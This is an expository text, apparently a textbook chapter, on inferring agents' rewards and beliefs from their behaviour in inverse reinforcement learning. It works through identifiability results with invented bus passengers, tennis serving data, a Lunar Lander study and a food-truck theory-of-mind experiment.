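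When rewards can depend on actions, every function v of the state gives a reward that fits the policy. In Greta's case, requiring this reward to be the same for both buses in each place fixed v. Without that requirement, there is again one free number per state, whatever the routes are.

The spare equation partly guards against wrongly assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Hugo's tastes happen to satisfy it, but arbitrary tastes in buses generally wouldn't, so an observer will often notice that a state-only reward doesn't fit. Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could then choose v by least squares, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. But many other rewards fit equally well, and the agent's real reward may depend heavily on actions.

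### A second environment

The rewards fitted to Dora's and Emil's habits gave different forecasts for what would happen if the company swapped the routes, so an observer could infer a passenger's reward from their choices after a swap. A passenger who then takes bus a on 19% of days must have Emil's reward, and one who still takes it on 50% must have Dora's. Any other share would also determine one reward, up to a constant. A lower discount factor under the old routes would distinguish the two passengers as well.

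Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Take a soft-optimal agent with the same r(s,a) in two environments, which may differ in their transition models, their discount factors or both. In each environment, r is a known function of the policy and an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives

λ log[π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)] = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s') − v₁(s) + γ₁ Σ p₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s').

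Each pair of state and action gives one such equation, so there are nk equations in 2n unknown values. If the equations determine the value functions up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, where P₁ and P₂ are that action's transition matrices in the two environments and I is the identity matrix. It then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factors differ, the test reduces to the rank condition for state-only rewards. Greta's latest routes satisfy that condition, so an observer who saw her and Hugo under two discount factors could tell them apart without assuming that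 buses don't matter.

Both groups tried this on simulated agents. In Cao and colleagues' earlier problem with ten states and five actions, the search had failed when it used only the agent's policy under a discount factor of 0.95. When they also included the agent's policy under a discount factor of 0.25, the search recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, the required value, in every one. They also recovered a reward on a grid of 100 squares from two agents, one that moved randomly 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time.

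Such pairs of environments are harder to find outside a simulator. We can't observe a person's discount factor directly, and Rust couldn't estimate Zurcher's with any precision. If γ is the probability that the run continues after each step, though, an experimenter may be able to change it by making the task more likely to end. Changes in the transition model are easier to find. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent while its environment changes, as environments in economics often do. This works only if the agent's reward stays the same and the agent knows about the change, since a passenger who still plans by the old timetable will mislead the observer.

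### Two environments that are almost the same

The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of both policies. If the bus company lowers the probability that bus a goes to the beach from 0.9 to just 0.89, the test still succeeds. But Emil now takes bus a on 49.8% of days and Dora on 50%, and an observer would need about 200,000 days of records for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the company swapped the routes completely, about ten days would be enough.

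Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) showed that when the observer has only a finite record of the agent's behaviour, passing the rank test does not guarantee a reward that carries over to new transition models. They replaced this yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that leave behaviour unaffected, and the measure is the angles between these sets. If the angles are large, a reward that nearly fits the behaviour in both environments is close to the true one, but if some are small, it can be very different.

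Errors in the transition model cause a similar problem, because a small error can raise the rank of a matrix that should fail the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. The smallest singular value of the stacked matrix is always zero because of the free constant, and the second smallest measures how far the matrix is from failing. If each transition matrix is accurate to within ε, the second smallest singular value should exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is again the number of actions.

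### A known last day

A known deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. Suppose Dora and Emil are on holiday and know which day is their last. On every earlier day, both take the crowded bus a half the time, as before. On the last day, where the bus will leave them tomorrow no longer matters, so Emil takes bus a only 33% of the time to avoid the crowd, while Dora still takes it half the time.

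Kim and colleagues study this kind of problem for agents whose actions have deterministic outcomes. The agent's reward function r(s,a) is the same at every step, and the observer knows how many steps there are. The probability that the agent follows a particular path from a given start is then proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. By comparing how often the agent takes different paths from the same start, the observer learns the differences between their total rewards. The observer can work out the rewards for single steps from these differences if the paths combine states and actions in enough different ways.

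They prove that, when the agent can get from any state and action to any other, whether the reward can be identified depends on the lengths of the loops the agent can make. If some number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop, the reward is not identifiable however long the deadline. Otherwise, it is identifiable up to a constant for any deadline that is long enough. The person who alternates between home and her daytime places makes only loops of even length, so the observer can never tell whether she enjoys her evenings or her days. If she could also stay at home for a day, there would be a loop of length 1, and the observer could tell if the deadline were long enough. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to know how a mouse values cheese, the scent of a mate and the risk of a trap should use a maze that lets the mouse stay where it is.

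Cao and colleagues extended the result to actions with uncertain outcomes. It holds if the observer knows what the final state is worth to the agent and each state again offers as many actions with linearly independent outcomes as there are possible next states.

### Environments that the observer designs

An experimenter who builds the maze can choose the transition model. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh ask how much this helps when the agent always chooses perfectly and its reward depends only on the state. No set of experiments could reveal the zero point or the scale of such an agent's reward, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. They set these limits aside as matters of representation and show that well-chosen experiments can remove the rest of the ambiguity.

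They first suppose that the experimenter can set every transition probability at will. The procedure has two stages:

1. Find the best and the worst state by a knockout tournament. Put the states into pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.
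2. Place every other state on the scale between those two. In state s, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it gambles, lower the chance of the best state, and if it stays, raise it. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the reward of s.

With 100 states, seven rounds find the best state and seven more find the worst. Seven more environments are enough to place the other 98 states to within 1% of the distance between worst and best, because the experimenter can search for all their values of α at the same time. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. The gambles are the kind of lottery that Karni and Schmeidler asked people to imagine, but here the agent actually has to choose.

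Nobody can rearrange a real environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. A single maze may show that the agent always takes the shortest path to the best square, but it may not show that the agent also likes to pass through a square with a reward of 1 on the way. Adding a wall that makes the best square hard to reach can reveal this preference.

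Their method chooses mazes one at a time, looking for the maze that is sure to rule out the largest volume of the rewards that still fit, whichever of them is the true one. They prove that the number of experiments this greedy rule needs is within a logarithmic factor of the number needed by the best possible plan. The table gives the largest error in any square's reward, averaged over 20 simulations in which the experimenter saw the agent's whole policy in each maze.

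| Choice of mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze, with the best of many settings | more than 5 |
| 25 mazes, best random method | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes, greedy method | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, greedy method | 0.27 |

The random methods seemed to stop improving towards the end, probably because typical random mazes provided no further information about the reward. However, the simulated agents never made mistakes. If a real mouse took a single wrong turn, the method could permanently rule out the true reward.

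### Carrying a reward to a new environment

An observer often wants only to predict behaviour in one new environment, which doesn't require knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues work out when observing an agent in two known environments is enough to predict its behaviour in a third. It is enough if observing the agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. Every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in the first two then leads to the correct behaviour in the third, even if those rewards differ in other ways. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

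Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 squares with wind from four directions. The wind pushes the agent one square further at each step, and the agent cannot influence it, so the reward is not identifiable. But once they had observed four agents, each with its own probabilities for the four winds, observing a fifth added nothing. A reward that fitted those four agents gave the correct policy for new wind probabilities. They conjecture that the number of agents needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

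Their other test used a standard economic model of a firm that decides each year how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states. Data from two firms with different amounts of random variation gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but were still enough to predict how a third firm with much more variable productivity would invest. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, remaining capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly. The reward was then not even uncertain by a constant, because no combination of the three items is the same in all circumstances.

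All these results assume that r(s,a) is the same in every environment, which isn't true of everyone. For example, Bea's average penalty for the route with a change disappeared once the trains began to wait. An observer who pooled her choices from before and after, and assumed a fixed r(s,a), would be trying to estimate a single value for a penalty that had two.

Changing only the discount factor avoids this, because the averages stay the same. But the observer then recovers a reward averaged over one timetable. Felix, who pays a fee whenever a trip ends at the beach, would behave like Emil under both discount factors. The observer would recover Emil's four rewards and predict that, after the routes are swapped, Felix will take bus a on 19% of days, when the correct figure is 50%.

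Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed that when rewards attach to whole transitions and the outcome probabilities of every action change, behaviour in the old environment puts no limit on what the agent might do in the new one. Suppose a bus can end up in two places, with different probabilities under the old routes and the new ones. The observer can choose rewards for the two arrivals so that their average is correct under the old routes and any number he likes under the new ones, because he has two equations in two unknowns. More timetables narrow the possibilities, but no number of them would separate Felix from Dora, who behave alike under any routes.

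Even with a reward of the right form, errors made in the old environment can grow in the new one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for an observer who has already settled the ambiguity with an anchor. The obvious method solves the Bellman equations of the old environment to get the reward, then uses that reward to solve the equations of the new environment. Any error in the first step carries over into the reward used in the second.

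Hao and colleagues instead solve both sets of equations together, as a *minimax* problem. One part of the program generates candidate value functions for the two environments, while another searches for weighted combinations of states and actions in which the Bellman equations fail. They prove that, close to the solution, leftover inaccuracy in the old environment's equations no longer has a first-order effect on the values in the new one. Halving that inaccuracy cuts its effect to roughly a quarter instead of a half. Both methods still have errors from estimating the transition probabilities.

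They compared the methods on a simulator of patients with sepsis, which has 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The reward came from simulated expert treatment in the original simulator. The new environment differed in its patient dynamics, discount factor and noise level. With 2,500 recorded patients from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment policy hardly improved, and its shortfall from the best possible return fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. This is because a policy depends only on how the actions in each state compare, and the two-step method already ranked them nearly as well.

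The anchor in this experiment was the reward for giving no treatment, which the researchers knew because they had built the simulator. In a real hospital, someone would have to decide what reward a doctor gets from leaving each kind of patient untreated. A mistake in that reward would affect the forecasts for the new hospital just as the missing $4,000 affected the forecast for more durable engines, and neither method would detect it.

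## When the agent's model of the world is unknown: tennis serves and a simulated lander

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent knows the true transition model. But Clara overestimated how often she would miss her connection, so an observer who assumed her beliefs were accurate inferred a dislike she didn't have. An observer who tries to infer her beliefs from her choices too can't rule out any of them if every reward function r(s,a) is allowed.

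### Every belief fits some reward

Write p̂(s'|s,a) for the transition model the agent believes in. She plans with these probabilities whether or not they are true, so the formula of Cao and colleagues for the rewards that fit a policy works with p̂ in place of p:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p̂(s'|s,a) v(s').

For any p̂ and any function v, this reward makes π soft-optimal for an agent who believes p̂. If v is zero everywhere, the last two terms vanish, leaving the reward λ log π(a|s), which makes π soft-optimal whatever the agent believes.

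Ida takes the same two buses as Emil, each on half her days, with γ = 0.9 and a noise level of 1. Like him, she gets one more unit of reward for a day at the beach than for a day in town. But she has mixed up the routes and thinks that bus b is the one that usually goes to the beach. The formula then implies that she enjoys riding bus a 0.72 units more than bus b, whereas Emil enjoys it 0.72 units less. If someone shows them both a map, Emil will still take each bus on half his days. Ida will learn that bus a, which she already prefers riding, is also the one that usually goes to the beach, and she will take it on 81% of days.

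Restricting the reward helps a little. If Greta cares only about places but is wrong about the routes, her log-odds will usually fail the test for a state-only reward. But a taste for particular buses could also make them fail, and the observer couldn't tell which was the cause.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an expert's reward and believed transition model together. An action can look attractive either because its reward is high or because the expert is too optimistic about where it leads, so their method starts from a prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions were likely. As the weight on this prior grows, the method approaches rational expectations. The observer has to choose the weight, which determines how readily odd choices are attributed to mistaken beliefs.

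### Tennis players who want to win

If the observer knows the reward, they can use an agent's choices to infer its beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) infers what professional tennis players believe by assuming that they want to win. John Rust, who studied the bus engines, co-wrote the paper.

In a service game, one player serves every point until someone has won at least four points and leads by two. If the first serve misses, the server gets a second. He can aim each serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The data come from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record matches shot by shot. The main analysis covers ten pairings among six men who had all been ranked first in the world, with 1,050 to 2,372 hard-court serves per pairing.

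The state consists of the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. The directions are there because repeating a serve may make it more accurate, or easier to return, an effect the researchers call muscle memory. There are 298 states in all. Winning the game has a reward of 1 and losing it a reward of 0. The rules of tennis determine how each point changes the score, so the server needs beliefs about only two things for each direction: the probability that the serve lands in, and the probability that he wins the rally if it does. On a first serve, the value of a direction is

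P(in) × [P(win) × V(point won) + (1 − P(win)) × V(point lost)] + (1 − P(in)) × V(second serve).

Even with the reward known, the observer has too little to go on. There could be 1,788 different believed probabilities, two for each direction in each state, but the choice frequencies supply only 596 independent numbers. Anderson and colleagues therefore add several restrictions:

- The probabilities depend on the side of the court, the direction, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether the serve repeats the direction of the last first serve to the same side. They don't depend on the score. This leaves 32 parameters.
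- The probabilities stay the same over the years. The researchers tested this on the recorded outcomes and could not reject it for any of the ten pairings.
- The receiver doesn't react to a temporary change in the server's choices.

They also looked for the beliefs that made both the serve directions and the recorded outcomes as likely as possible, rather than fitting the choices alone. Including the outcomes pulls the estimates towards the truth. This is the same compromise as in Wei and colleagues' method, here with a weight of one and a known reward.

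The researchers fitted three versions of the server, one that plans for the whole game, one that plans only for the current point, and one that plans only for the current serve. The table compares how often servers won with how often they should have expected to win, given the beliefs inferred under two of these versions. The last column gives the win rate they could have reached, according to the recorded outcomes, by always serving in the best direction.

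| Server and receiver | Games won | Expected, if he plans for the game | Expected, if he plans for the point | With the best directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 71% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 76% | 82% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 72% | 87% |

The estimated noise levels were very small. A server with so little noise would nearly always choose the direction he thought best, so he would mix directions, as the players do, only if he believed they were almost equally good. The recorded outcomes suggest that the directions differ more than that. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main weakness is mistaken beliefs rather than poor planning, because with accurate beliefs a server who thought only about the current point would do almost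 as well as one who planned the whole game.

The beliefs an observer infers depend on how far ahead he assumes the server plans. If Nadal plans for the whole game against Federer, he must be far too pessimistic, but if he plans only for the point, his overall expectation is about right. Assuming that the server plans for the whole game gave the best account of only one of the ten pairings. Assuming that he plans for the point did best in four, and assuming that he plans for the serve did best in three. In the other two, a flexible statistical model with no planning did better than all three.

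The beliefs may be less wrong than they look. Walker and Wooders found in 2001 that servers won equally often in both directions, and a 2023 study of nearly 500,000 serves agreed. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result largely to allowing for muscle memory. When they left it out, they could reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairings, and they found clear evidence that muscle memory affects outcomes also in only two. Their large gains held up in one check for estimation error, in which they drew 500 alternative sets of probabilities consistent with the data and tried the same strategy against each.

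The model also treats the receiver as part of the environment, though the researchers acknowledge that a receiver would eventually learn a server's best directions and adapt. A server who avoids those directions for that reason may have accurate beliefs about his current chances, but the model would attribute his caution to false beliefs.

The reward is also uncertain. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database to study how much risk players take when serving. A riskier serve misses more often but wins more points outright. Players serve more cautiously than they should if they only want to win points. Dupuy assumes that they know their chances and choose perfectly, and explains the caution by a preference for winning through rallies. The estimated preference is positive for 119 of 151 players, and statistically significant for 76 of them. Without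 it, a player would win about 0.4 percentage points more of his service points and could expect to earn about $33,000 more at the US Open.

Dupuy studied risk and Anderson and colleagues studied direction, so their explanations are not about exactly the same choices. But each explanation depends on assuming what the other estimates. An observer will attribute a habit that lowers players' chance of winning to false beliefs if they assume that players only want to win, or to tastes if they assume that players' beliefs are accurate.

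### Pilots of a simulated lander

An experimenter can avoid some of this doubt by telling people what to aim for. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. Each player attempted each task five times without assistance.

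The method assumes that players are soft-optimal under the physics they believe in. It looks for a believed transition model, shared by all the tasks, and a set of Q-values for each task that make the recorded actions as likely as possible while satisfying the soft Bellman equation as closely as possible. Reddy and colleagues explain that with only one task, the method could conclude that the player expects every action to lead to the best possible next state, such as the target itself. That belief is hard to reconcile with what the player does when the target moves.

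The researchers first tested the method on simulated players whose beliefs they had chosen. In one test, players on a grid of 49 squares had confused the direction buttons, so one might press "left" to go down. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. In another test, a simulated player steered a moving object as if it had no inertia, and the method correctly inferred this mistake.

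For the human players, Reddy and colleagues limited the possible beliefs to versions of the game that varied in seven parameters, including engine power and game speed. Speed mattered most. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and they often crashed as though they had underestimated gravity.

The researchers then used the inferred beliefs to help players control the lander. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the player expected the lander to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to that place in the real game. Each player flew 45 attempts with this help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and chance would produce differences this large less than once in 10,000 times. The table gives some of the other results. Ratings run from 1 (strongly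 disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |

The players' improvement shows that the inferred model is useful, but not that they believed the game was slow. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may also know how something works but plan with a simpler model because the real one takes too much thought. Slow reactions might have a similar effect. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would benefit anyone who couldn't keep up. These explanations lead to different advice, since a player with false beliefs needs instruction and one with slow reactions needs practice or a slower game.

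Once an observer has a model of someone's beliefs, he can use it to infer that person's rewards in tasks where the rewards are unknown. Reddy and colleagues did this for the simulated players who were confused about the buttons. A standard method failed to learn the players' rewards when it assumed they knew what the buttons did, but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs. A program that learned beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach. The two-step approach works only if the agent has the same beliefs in the new task.

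### Choices under every possible reward

The researchers could infer a game speed from just nine landing sites because they had narrowed the possible beliefs to a few settings. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, considers an observer who has far more data but no such restriction. Even if he sees the best actions of a perfectly optimal agent for every possible reward r(s,a), he can't recover the transition model the agent uses.

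Take two transition models, p₁ and p₂, with the same states, actions and discount factor. Batra proves that they give the same optimal actions for every r(s,a) exactly when there is an invertible matrix L, with rows that sum to one, such that

p₂(·|s,a) = [p₁(·|s,a) + (1/γ)(L − I)ₛ] L⁻¹

for every state and action. Here p(·|s,a) is the row of probabilities for the next state, I is the identity matrix, and (L − I)ₛ is the row of L − I for state s. If V is the value function under p₁, then LV is the value function under p₂.

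Batra's two-state example has γ = 0.8 and a matrix L with rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). We can apply it to an invented bus network where the first state is the town and the second is the beach. Jana believes the probabilities in the middle column, and the formula converts them into Karl's probabilities.

| Chance that the bus goes to the beach | Jana | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Bus a from town | 0.70 | 0.75 |
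| Bus b from town | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bus a from the beach | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bus b from the beach | 0.24 | 0.10 |

For bus a from town, Jana's row is (0.30, 0.70). The town row of L − I is (0.1, −0.1), and dividing it by 0.8 gives (0.125, −0.125). Adding this to Jana's row gives (0.425, 0.575), and multiplying by L⁻¹ gives (0.25, 0.75), which is Karl's row.

Suppose both get one more unit of reward for a day at the beach than for a day in town, and bus a costs 0.3 units more than bus b. Counting the future, Jana then values being at the beach 0.950 more than being in town. Karl values it only 0.855 more, but he thinks the choice of bus makes more difference to where he ends up. From town, Jana expects bus a to raise her chance of reaching the beach by 0.45, which is worth 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.950 = 0.342 to her. Karl expects it to raise his by 0.50, which is worth 0.8 × 0.50 × 0.855 = 0.342 to him.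 This is more than the extra fare of 0.3, so both take bus a. From the beach, the gain is only 0.274 for each, so both take bus b.

The same cancellation happens for any other r(s,a), because Karl's gap in value between the two places is always 0.9 times Jana's and his difference between the buses is always 1/0.9 times hers. To prove that every pair of indistinguishable models is related in this way, Batra uses the reward v(s) − γ Σ p₁(s'|s,a) v(s'), which makes every action equally good for someone who believes p₁. If p₂ leads to the same optimal actions, every action must be equally good under p₂ too. Comparing the Bellman equations for the two models then shows that the same matrix converts one model's values into the other's for every policy and reward.

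Noisy choices would not help the observer here, because the softmax rule depends only on Q(s,a) − V(s), and the two models agree on that difference for every action. If Jana and Karl were soft-optimal with the same noise level, Jana would take each bus as often as Karl under every r(s,a).

A transition model with n states and m actions per state has mn(n − 1) independent probabilities. When all the probabilities are positive, the model can vary in n(n − 1) directions near the true model without changing any optimal action. For Jana's network, that is two directions out of four. Adding actions makes these directions a smaller share of the total but doesn't eliminate them.

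### Bets on the next state

A bet can distinguish Jana from Karl. Each gains 0.4 units for taking bus a from the beach if it ends at the beach, and loses 0.6 if it ends in town, with no other rewards. Jana expects to gain 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so she doesn't mind which bus she takes. Karl expects to lose 0.1, so he avoids bus a.

The bet attaches a reward to a transition, r(s,a,s'). Batra proves that an observer who knows the optimal actions for every reward of this kind can recover the transition probabilities exactly in every state with at least two actions. In a state with only one action, the probabilities can remain unknown only if rewarding visits to that state would never change a choice anywhere.

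Rewards that depend only on the state reveal less than r(s,a). In another of Batra's examples, put in terms of buses, Lena and Milo have these beliefs about their chances of reaching the beach:

| | Lena | Milo |
|---|---|---|
| Bus a from town | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bus b from town | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bus a from the beach | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bus b from the beach | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lena and Milo both think bus b is more likely than bus a to go to the beach from either place. If they choose perfectly and care only about places, they always take bus b if they prefer the beach and bus a if they prefer the town, so an observer learns only which bus they think goes to the beach more often. A fare on one bus could reveal more, because Lena thinks the choice of bus matters more in town and Milo thinks it matters more at the beach. Noise in their choices would also reveal this difference. If they were soft-optimal,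 Lena's log-odds in town would be twice her log-odds at the beach, while Milo's log-odds in town would be a third of his log-odds at the beach.

Batra's observer sees only actions but has every reward available. How much a limited set of rewards would reveal is still an open problem. Batra contrasts this setting with work by Letcher and colleagues (2026), who start from numerical Q-values for a finite set of rewards. Q-values contain much more information than actions. If the observer knows r and Q for a task, he can calculate V, and the Bellman equation then gives the expected value of the next state for every action. With n states, n − 1 suitably different tasks are enough to solve for the probabilities. For Jana and Karl, one task would be enough, because the numbers 0.950 and 0.855 already distinguish them. An observer may be able to read Q-values out of a computer program, but a person's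 choices reveal only differences in Q between actions in the same state.

Richens and colleagues (2025), whose work Batra also discusses, start from an agent's policies for a rich set of goals. Some of these goals work like bets. For example, an agent might choose between the goal that a certain action leads to the beach at least six times in ten tries and the goal that it does so fewer than six times. Its choice shows roughly how likely it thinks the action is to lead there. If the agent is also good at achieving such goals, its beliefs must be close to the truth. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues inferred their players' beliefs from tasks the players mostly failed, and the model they recovered was meant to differ from the real game.

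### Accurate beliefs that still don't predict behaviour

An observer may fail to predict what an agent will do when conditions change, even if the agent knows exactly what each of its actions does under current conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that always choose what they believe is best. The observer knows what a system is trying to achieve and sees the results of all its decisions in one environment. The paper also assumes *grounding*, which means that the system's beliefs about those results are correct.

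In their example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Two patients in every five have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for one of these two, and treatment B works for both. Each treatment also works for one of the other three. Overall, A works for two patients in five and B for three, so the system prescribes B.

Now every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The observer knows how the treatments work for the two patients who already had good blood pressure, but the other three are a different kind of patient, and nobody has seen how they respond to the treatments when their blood pressure is good. The system might believe that B would work for all three and A for none, or the reverse. It could therefore estimate B's advantage in success rate at anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will prescribe.

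Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a decision. When the system has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out a treatment exactly when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another. Suppose nine in ten patients already had good blood pressure, and B worked for all of these and A for none. With the drug, B would work for at least 90% of patients and A for at most 10%, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't prescribe A. Such predictions are easier the more common the new conditions already are in the old data.

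In the original example, more data from the old environment wouldn't narrow the range, because all the beliefs agree about that environment. The observer would need to see what happens when someone changes a patient's blood pressure, and to know that the system had learned from the result. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour alone also can't establish whether an AI system believes its own decisions are fair or harmful, since these judgements depend on what would have happened otherwise.

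### Small errors in the transition model or discount factor

The observer often has to assume a transition model and a discount factor for the agent. Skalse and Abate found that even a slight error in either can badly distort the inferred reward. This happens because potential shaping can be arbitrarily large but cancels only under the agent's own transition probabilities and discount factor.

A hypothetical passenger has Emil's tastes multiplied by 100. The beach is worth 100 units more to him than the town, and he dislikes bus a by 72. With γ = 0.9, bus a's better chance of reaching the beach is also worth 72 units, so he takes each bus half the time. An observer who thinks γ is 0.89 values that better chance at only 71.2 units. He expects someone with these tastes to take bus a on 31% of days, not half, so he rejects the true reward. If he has γ right but thinks bus a reaches the beach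 89% of the time instead of 90%, he expects 29% and rejects it too.

Suppose the observer keeps γ at 0.89 and already knows how much the passenger likes the beach. To fit the data, he estimates the passenger's dislike of bus a at 71.2. If he then corrects the discount factor but keeps this estimate, he predicts that the passenger will take bus a on 69% of days instead of 50%. If the tastes were ten times stronger still, he would predict over 99.9%. A bound on the error in γ therefore does not bound the error in the reward unless the observer also knows how strong the tastes could be relative to the noise.

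An observer who only wants to imitate an expert in the same environment faces less risk. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between an imitator's return and the expert's. Under certain conditions, the difference is small if the imitator's policy is close to the expert's and the estimated transition model is accurate in the situations the expert encounters. But the part of the bound due to transition-model errors grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99.

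## When the agent has not seen everything: food trucks and restaurants

The tennis players may have misjudged what their serves would do. A person can also know what every action does but not know a fact about the situation, such as which restaurants are open. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) examines how people interpret the behaviour of someone who lacks such a fact.

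A student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but the campus has only two parking spots for them. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, people who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and hoped to find it behind the building.

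### A preference for something absent

Bayes' rule shows why this conclusion is reasonable. For each combination of a belief and a reward function,

P(belief, reward | actions) is proportional to P(actions | belief, reward) × P(belief, reward).

In a simplified version, the student values his favourite truck at 10 units, his second choice at 5 and his last choice at 0. Going round the building subtracts 2 units, and coming back subtracts another 2. The noise level is 1. The observer initially considers all six orders of preference equally likely. The observer also thinks it equally likely that the student is 90% sure of finding the Mexican truck in the far spot or 90% sure of finding the Lebanese one there, which makes twelve combinations of preference and belief.

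Take a student who likes Mexican best and Lebanese least, and who expects the Mexican truck. Eating at the Korean truck straight away is worth 5. Going to look is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 − 2 = 7.3, where the 3 is the value of a Korean meal after the walk back. By the softmax rule, he goes to look 91% of the time. If he then finds the Lebanese truck, he turns back 95% of the time, so the whole walk has a probability of about 0.87. A student who liked Korean best would set off round the building less than 2% of the time, and one who liked Lebanese best would almost never turn back. Repeating the calculation for all twelve combinations and rescaling gives these probabilities:

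| | After he passes the Korean truck | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|
| He likes Mexican best | 49% | 93% |
| He likes Lebanese best | 49% | 0.1% |
| He likes Korean best | 1% | 7% |
| He expected the Mexican truck | 50% | 93% |

The observer has to infer the belief and the preference together. If the observer knew that the student had expected the Lebanese truck, the probability that he likes Mexican best would be only 49%. It would be just as likely that he likes Korean best and went round the building on a whim.

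An observer who assumed that the student already knew where all the trucks were would get the wrong answer. Such a student would know that the Mexican truck had not come, so his walk would be almost no evidence about how much he likes Mexican food. The observer would leave the probability that Mexican is his favourite at one in three and conclude that Korean is his favourite, with a probability of 65%.

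### Comparing the model with people's judgements

Baker and colleagues used a more detailed version of the same calculation. Their student moves on a grid, and each step reduces his total reward by one unit. Each truck can have one of seven rewards from −20 to 100. The model calculates what the student can see from each square, updates his belief accordingly, and applies the softmax rule to the value of each action given that belief.

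They showed 16 people 78 short animations, which varied in the shape of the building, the starting point, the path, and whether there was a second truck. Shading marked what the student couldn't see. Participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected, before setting off, to find in the far spot. The 2011 analysis used only the 54 animations that ran to the end, because many participants found the interrupted ones confusing. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) apparently reanalysed the same ratings. It included the interrupted animations but left out five in which no belief or preference could make the path efficient. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and the average ratings.

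| Model of the student | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| He knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| He never updates his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs him nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| No mental states, only movement cues | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

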